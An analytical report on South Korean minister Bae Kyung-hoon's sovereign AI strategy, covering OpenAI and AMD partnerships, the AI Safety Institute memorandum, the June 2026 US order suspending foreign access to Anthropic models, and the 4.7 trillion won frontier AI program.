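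OpenAI's sales to Korean organizations have gone better than its building plans. The number of ChatGPT Enterprise users at Korean companies and institutions grew about 28-fold in the year to August 2026, KSL reported. OpenAI would not give the number of users, so the growth may have started from a very small base. Samsung Electronics confirmed plans to give all its employees ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, according to Han. In June, it had also allowed staff in its phone, television and appliance division to use models from Google and Anthropic.

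According to Han, OpenAI also signed memorandums with the Korea Electric Power Corporation, the Korea Water Resources Corporation and the Korea Technology Finance Corporation, all public bodies, to help them adopt AI. (The English translation names Samsung as the signatory, but the rest of the passage is about OpenAI.) The agreements fit the public-sector part of the ministry's memorandum, but Han does not say that the ministry arranged them or what the three bodies would buy.

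The "Korea Cyber Action Plan" is OpenAI's program to give the Korean government, public institutions and companies access to AI tools for defending computer systems. It is based on Daybreak, OpenAI's wider cybersecurity initiative. In September Kim said that Samsung SDS was the Korean pilot partner and that Samsung companies would use the cybersecurity models first, followed by other companies if the pilot went well. OpenAI runs a separate program for the government and works with several agencies, including the Korea Internet & Security Agency. Kim also said OpenAI was trying to give the government rapid access to its most advanced models, but did not say whether that meant before their public release.

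### The AI Safety Institute's memorandum

The clearest result of the ministry's own talks with OpenAI is a memorandum on testing AI for dangers, which Korea's AI Safety Institute and OpenAI signed on 16 June 2026. According to Digital Today, it extended the October 2025 agreement and came out of two meetings in 2026 between the ministry's second vice minister and senior OpenAI officials. Lee Jin-soo, a director general, spoke for the ministry at the signing. Digital Today's article does not mention Bae.

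The institute and OpenAI agreed to share methods and benchmarks for evaluating AI in high-risk fields. They would also exchange technical information for tests suited to the Korean language and society, and work on evaluation methods that other countries could use. MLex's *South Korea's AI Safety Institute, OpenAI sign MOU on AI safety* (2026) noted that Korea was the fourth country whose safety institute had made such an agreement with OpenAI, after the United States, Britain and Japan.

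The reported terms do not include access to models before release. An institute that gets only methods and benchmarks cannot examine a new model until the public can, when users already have access to any dangerous abilities. Its tests could still inform Korean regulators and buyers, and OpenAI could choose to use the Korean-language ones before a release. The two sides had not settled specific tasks and a schedule when they signed, so early access might come later.

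## How has Bae squared foreign partnerships with sovereign AI?

Judging by his public remarks, Bae's answer seems to be a division of labor. Foreign companies bring chips, investment and customers, while Korea keeps its own models so that no supplier can cut it off or dictate the price. This account is partly inferred. Bae stated most of these points separately, but it is unclear whether he ever said directly how the OpenAI memorandum fitted with his support for Korean models.

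### What he said before and after the OpenAI deal

On 17 July 2025, newly in office, Bae repeated what he had said at his hearing, that Korea could not rely solely on foreign solutions, according to Asia Business Daily's *Baek Kyun, New Science and ICT Minister*. He went further on 12 September, less than three weeks before the memorandum, when a reporter asked how he would cooperate with global technology companies. According to Asia Business Daily's *Press Conference Marks 50 Days Ahead of Ministry's Upgrade*, Bae said that competing with them one-on-one on foundation models was difficult, but that Korea must also have models that could compete. He said Korea should "collaborate to secure what we need" and attract American capital and technology in the areas where it was strong. He added that he did not want to define Korean AI solely as sovereign AI.

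At the same event he said that Korea's model should rank among the world's top three, which is hard to reconcile with the admission about big technology companies. He was probably thinking of free rivals. He wanted to release the Korean models openly so that people would choose them over Meta's Llama or the Chinese model Qwen, according to Bizhankook's *Minister of Science and ICT Bae Kyung-hoon*.

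A reporter also asked whether adapting imported models for Korean industries would count as sovereign AI. Bae replied that Korea could not create specialized models without AI technology under its own control. That was an overstatement in 2025, when anyone could download an open-weight model and adapt it. It would be true if good open models were no longer available, a worry he returned to the following summer.

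On 13 October, twelve days after the memorandum, a National Assembly committee audited Bae's ministry. Bae began by promising to spread independently developed models throughout the economy. Financial News' *Deputy Prime Minister Bae Kyung-hoon* (2025) does not mention OpenAI in its account of his opening remarks.

Bae told a press conference on 29 May 2026 that global partnerships could not replace Korea's own AI capability, because without it the country could not apply AI in ways that suited its needs. He gave cybersecurity as an example, The Investor reported.

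### Chips from Nvidia, then from AMD

Bae relies on foreign firms for chips and has been open about it. In September 2025 he conceded that Korean NPUs could not match Nvidia's GPUs, though he thought they could handle inference, and he promised to foster a "K-Nvidia" by 2030. He also raised the national target from 50,000 GPUs to 200,000 by 2030, because the old figure covered only 30 percent of the demand from universities and smaller companies. Nvidia then agreed to supply Korea with 260,000.

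By May 2026, reporters were asking Bae about other suppliers. He said AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor in GPUs, could be a partner, as could Intel. But he cared more about getting Korean AI chips into the government's existing GPU purchases than about strengthening ties with any particular foreign company.

Two months later he signed a partnership with AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, as 박 (2026) reported on 27 July in *AMD, 국산 NPU 생태계 힘 보탠다...한국에 R&D센터 설립*. The ministry and AMD would explore systems that combine AMD's processors with Korean NPUs, so that Korea could move "beyond a single-vendor approach". AMD called itself a "full-stack sovereign AI partner", a very loose use of "sovereign" for a foreign company. It also proposed an online space where Korean developers would publish models optimized for its hardware. Like the OpenAI memorandum, the announcement gives no purchase volumes,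 and the two sides had yet to define the scope and location of their programs.

On 20 August Bae told chip companies that building an AI data center took more than filling racks with "specific foreign GPUs such as Nvidia's". On the same occasion, AMD promised a research center in Korea by the end of the year, its first such center in Asia, and said it might install its Helios computing racks in the country in 2027. Kim Han-joon, chief technology officer of FuriosaAI, the Korean NPU maker in LG's consortium, said that a buyer tied to one vendor could lose its options on both price and supply, according to 서 (2026), in *배경훈 부총리 "특정 외산 GPU만으로 안돼"*.

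A second vendor helps with price and shortages, but it offers little protection if Washington restricts chip exports, because AMD and Nvidia are both subject to American export controls. Only the Korean NPUs would reduce that risk, and Bae's 2025 claim for them covered only inference. Training a competitive model would still require American processors.

Korea's reliance on Nvidia was plain again in November 2026, when Jensen Huang resigned as the company's chief executive and Bae, a deputy prime minister, had to reassure the public. The ministry met with Nvidia the morning after the announcement. Bae then wrote on Facebook that Nvidia had reaffirmed the supply of 260,000 GPUs and its joint projects, including one to connect Korean AI chips to Nvidia's platform. The government had secured about 21,000 of the 35,000 GPUs it was buying directly, counted in units of Nvidia's B200, and expected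 the rest by early 2027. *배경훈 부총리 "젠슨 황 사임에도 GPU 공급·협력 계속"* (안, 2026) reported that it was getting another 15,000 through the National AI Computing Center.

### The American order of June 2026

Korea lost access to two foreign models on 12 June 2026. The US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered the American developer Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by blocking all users worldwide, according to *'AI 주권'시대...K-AI 생태계 구축 전략 시급* (이, 2026). Mythos 5 was available only to vetted organizations. Fable 5, the public version built on it, blocked sensitive uses such as writing malware.

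Anthropic opened its Seoul office five days later. Co-founder Tom Brown was supposed to attend, but the company had sent him to Washington to deal with the order. Chris Ciauri, who runs Anthropic's international business, told reporters the block was temporary and he was confident of a solution within days. He described the weakness that had prompted the order as minor and said other public models shared it. It is unclear when, or on what terms, the restriction ended.

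The damage in Korea was limited but embarrassing. On 2 June Anthropic had expanded Project Glasswing, in which selected organizations use Mythos to find and repair software flaws. The new members reportedly included the Korea Internet & Security Agency, Samsung Electronics, SK hynix and SK Telecom, and they lost access before they had made serious use of it. Anthropic's older models kept working, which mattered to companies such as Naver. *앤트로픽, 한국 법인 본격 가동…"수출통제 곧 해결"* (이, 2026) reported that Naver had given the coding tool Claude Code to its whole engineering organization. Naver had led one of the five consortia chosen in 2025 to build Korea's own models.

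Bae responded on 19 June, at an event on AI for robots and factories. He said a country without its own AI "ends up having to depend on someone", and one that did not take the lead would struggle even to keep up with the great powers (안, 2026, *배경훈 부총리 "AI 3강 넘어 '피지컬 AI 1강' 성장해야"*).

The order is the best evidence for Bae's position, and in one respect it is a stronger argument than his own. He had mostly warned about foreign companies, but here the company wanted to keep serving its customers and its government stopped it, so no agreement with the company could have helped. A data center in Korea wouldn't have helped either, because the order applied to users based on their nationality, regardless of where the machines were. If Washington issued the same order to OpenAI, the company would have to turn Koreans away even if Stargate Korea were running perfectly.

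A domestic model would have kept working, but it could have replaced Mythos 5 only if it were nearly as good at finding software flaws. Bae thought Korea could get partway to that level by training existing Korean models further on security data. He planned to deploy such a model in the public sector before the end of 2026. Korean companies were still willing to work with Anthropic. SK Telecom agreed to work with it on very large data centers six weeks after the order.

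### Nuclear weapons and hundredfold prices

At a press conference on 20 July 2026 marking his first anniversary in office, Bae said governments would increasingly try to control frontier models because "they're almost like nuclear weapons". He asked whether Koreans could keep using their present AI services if these suddenly stopped or became 20 or 100 times more expensive. Without its own AI capability, he said, Korea could become subordinate to global companies or subject to their pricing (서, 2026, *배경훈 부총리 "독자 AI 확보 못하면 글로벌 기업에 종속"*).

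Bae did not explain how prices would rise a hundredfold. While OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compete for the same customers, and Chinese developers give away good models, a single company could not raise its prices that much without losing most of its business. Governments would have to restrict several suppliers at once. Such restrictions were easier to imagine after June, although a cut-off still seems the more likely danger.

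Bae also argued against relying on open models, as Merve Hickok had recommended doing. He said that the United States had already moved from open models toward closed ones and that China might eventually do the same (Lee, 2026, *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year*). His worry is reasonable, because Koreans could keep a model they had already downloaded, but it would soon be out of date.

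The nuclear comparison supports his case less than it seems to, because South Korea has no nuclear weapons and has relied on American ones for its defense for decades. Someone could accept the comparison and conclude that Korea should seek a firm promise of AI access from the United States, which would cost far less than building a frontier model.

Bae's plans for other countries follow the same logic, with Korea as the supplier. He wanted to offer models, services, NPUs and software platforms as one package. He said that many countries in Europe, the Middle East and Southeast Asia would rather work with Korea than with the United States or China, and saw it as an equal partner. These countries would still depend on a foreign supplier, though perhaps one they found less intimidating.

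### Two tracks

At the July press conference, Bae called for a program to try to build a frontier model, alongside the national AI foundation model project, which would continue to serve industry and public services. He cited Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese startup Moonshot AI, as proof that a challenger could get close to the best American models at relatively low cost.

Bae called for Korean frontier models on 29 May, two weeks before the American order strengthened the case for a frontier program. His second vice minister, Ryu Jemyung, traced the change of thinking to April, when Anthropic previewed the first Mythos model. At the audit of 6 October, Bae said that he had proposed the program himself and discussed it with the president's office and the budget authorities, according to 서's *배경훈 부총리 "4.6조 프론티어 AI, 내가 발제…청와대·재정당국과 논의"* (2026).

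Ryu had presented the budget four days earlier. The state would invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion), over twenty times what it first committed to the existing project. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) gives most of the details.

| | Existing project | Frontier program |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Models for industry and public services, close to widely used open-weight models | A model that can compete with the leading Chinese open models |
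| Form of support | Grants, data and loaned GPUs | Equity investment, matched by private money |
| Chips | About 1,000 GPUs for each of two finalists in 2027 | 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs |
| Next step | Choice of the two finalists, expected in February 2027 | Start in March 2027 |

The government expects to spend 3.9 trillion of the 4.7 trillion won on the GPUs and 0.8 trillion on training data. About 83 percent of the public money for Korea's most ambitious attempt at AI independence would go to chips from one American company. Bae's July estimate of the hardware cost for such a model was lower, at 3.5 trillion won, though the two figures may not cover the same equipment.

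Buying foreign chips is partly consistent with sovereign AI, because a GPU in a Korean data center keeps working if the supplier stops selling. A foreign model that Koreans reach over the internet can disappear overnight, as Fable 5 did. The protection lasts a few years, until the next generation makes the chips uncompetitive. Some of the money may also return to Korea, since Nvidia buys HBM from Korean manufacturers. But the program does not give Korea control over price, which was half of Bae's argument in July, because Korea has to pay what the processor supplier charges instead of what AI service companies charge.

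The program's size, which could reach 16 trillion won with the private contribution, also drew political criticism. Park Jeong-ha, an opposition lawmaker, objected on 23 October that a company with that much capital could become a monopoly for a favored few and that the government might pressure businesses to invest. Bae replied that the program was separate in order to avoid favoritism. The ministry had first considered giving the frontier work to the two finalists of the existing project, but giving them ten times as many GPUs would have looked like favoritism. It switched to an open call and to equity instead of grants, according to 서 (2026), in *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*.

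### Would anyone use the lesser model?

Lee Seong-yeob, a professor of technology management at Korea University, doubts that the two tracks can stay separate. Lee argues that companies and public bodies will use a Korean frontier model, once it exists, instead of the older project's products, so the government might do better to concentrate its resources on the frontier. Choi Kyoung-jin, director of an AI policy center at Gachon University, points out that the older project also set out to build a frontier model. The frontier moves every year, so Choi wants the government to define its target and how long reaching it will take. Choi also suggests upgrading existing models and avoiding paying twice for the same data. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reported both objections.

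Bae had already responded at the audit on 6 October, saying that the existing project would spread AI through industry and the public sector, while a frontier model was necessary for cybersecurity and unsolved scientific problems. This doesn't really answer Lee's objection, because a model that can do the harder work can usually do the easier work too. A better reply would be that large models are expensive to run, and a factory or a district office may need only a smaller one. Choi's question about the goal remains open. The existing project began with a target of 95 percent of the leading models' performance, but in October Bae spoke only of getting close to widely used open models.

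OpenAI has not treated Korean models as a threat. The dual-track strategy in its October 2025 Blueprint is close to Bae's division of labor. OpenAI was in a strong enough position to be generous. It had 17 million ChatGPT users in Korea when it released the document, according to Asia Business Daily's *Chris Lehane, OpenAI Chief Global Affairs Officer, Holds Media Briefing*.

The two sides do compete for the general public. Bae's ministry is preparing a chatbot and personal AI agents built on Korean models, and wants to offer them free to every citizen through 2028. Money Today's *Bae Kyung-hoon* (2026) reported that at the project's first meeting, on 4 September 2026, Bae warned that the service would fail unless it differed from foreign AI, and said that citizens had to say "wow". The ministry had signed a partnership with OpenAI, but this service would compete directly with ChatGPT, and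 Bae seems to have expected people to choose ChatGPT unless the Korean service offered them something different.

### "Speed responsibility"

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing the development of frontier AI so that safety measures could catch up. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, agreed with the general direction. Four days later, Bae responded on social media that AI needed "speed responsibility", not speed control.

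Bae wrote in a post that Korea could not slow down on AI. Countries already ahead could moderate their pace, he argued, but Korea was still catching up and had to create new markets. He expected the gap between countries with and without frontier AI to affect their economies and security as well as their technology. He accepted that AI carried serious and unpredictable risks, and wanted Korea to accelerate research and industrial use while fitting "brakes that work properly". The post appears in 안 (2026), *배경훈 부총리 "AI에 필요한 건 '속도조절'이 아니라 '속도책임'"*.

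Korean developers made much the same case at a government committee's seminar on 1 October. Kim Sung-hoon, the head of Upstage, said Korea should first acquire AI that can improve itself and only then consider slowing down. Choi Dae-seon, who leads an AI safety research center at Soongsil University, cautioned that existing rules could not adequately manage the risks of frontier models (서, 2026, *하정우 부위원장 "안전한 프론티어 AI 역량 확보는 선택 아닌 필수"*). Five days later, Bae told lawmakers that Amodei's warnings were self-contradictory (이, 2026, *배경훈, 아모데이 AI 위험 경고에 "이율배반적"*).

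Bae is right that a slowdown in Korea alone would do little for the world's safety, since the most dangerous models are being built elsewhere. A slowdown among the leaders would also help Korea catch up. His position gets harder to defend if Korea's frontier program succeeds, because Korea's pace would then matter too. And if frontier models are almost like nuclear weapons, each additional country that builds one adds to the danger. In the reported parts of his post, Bae mentions preparations for applying Korea's AI Basic Act, but no test that a Korean frontier model would have to pass before release.
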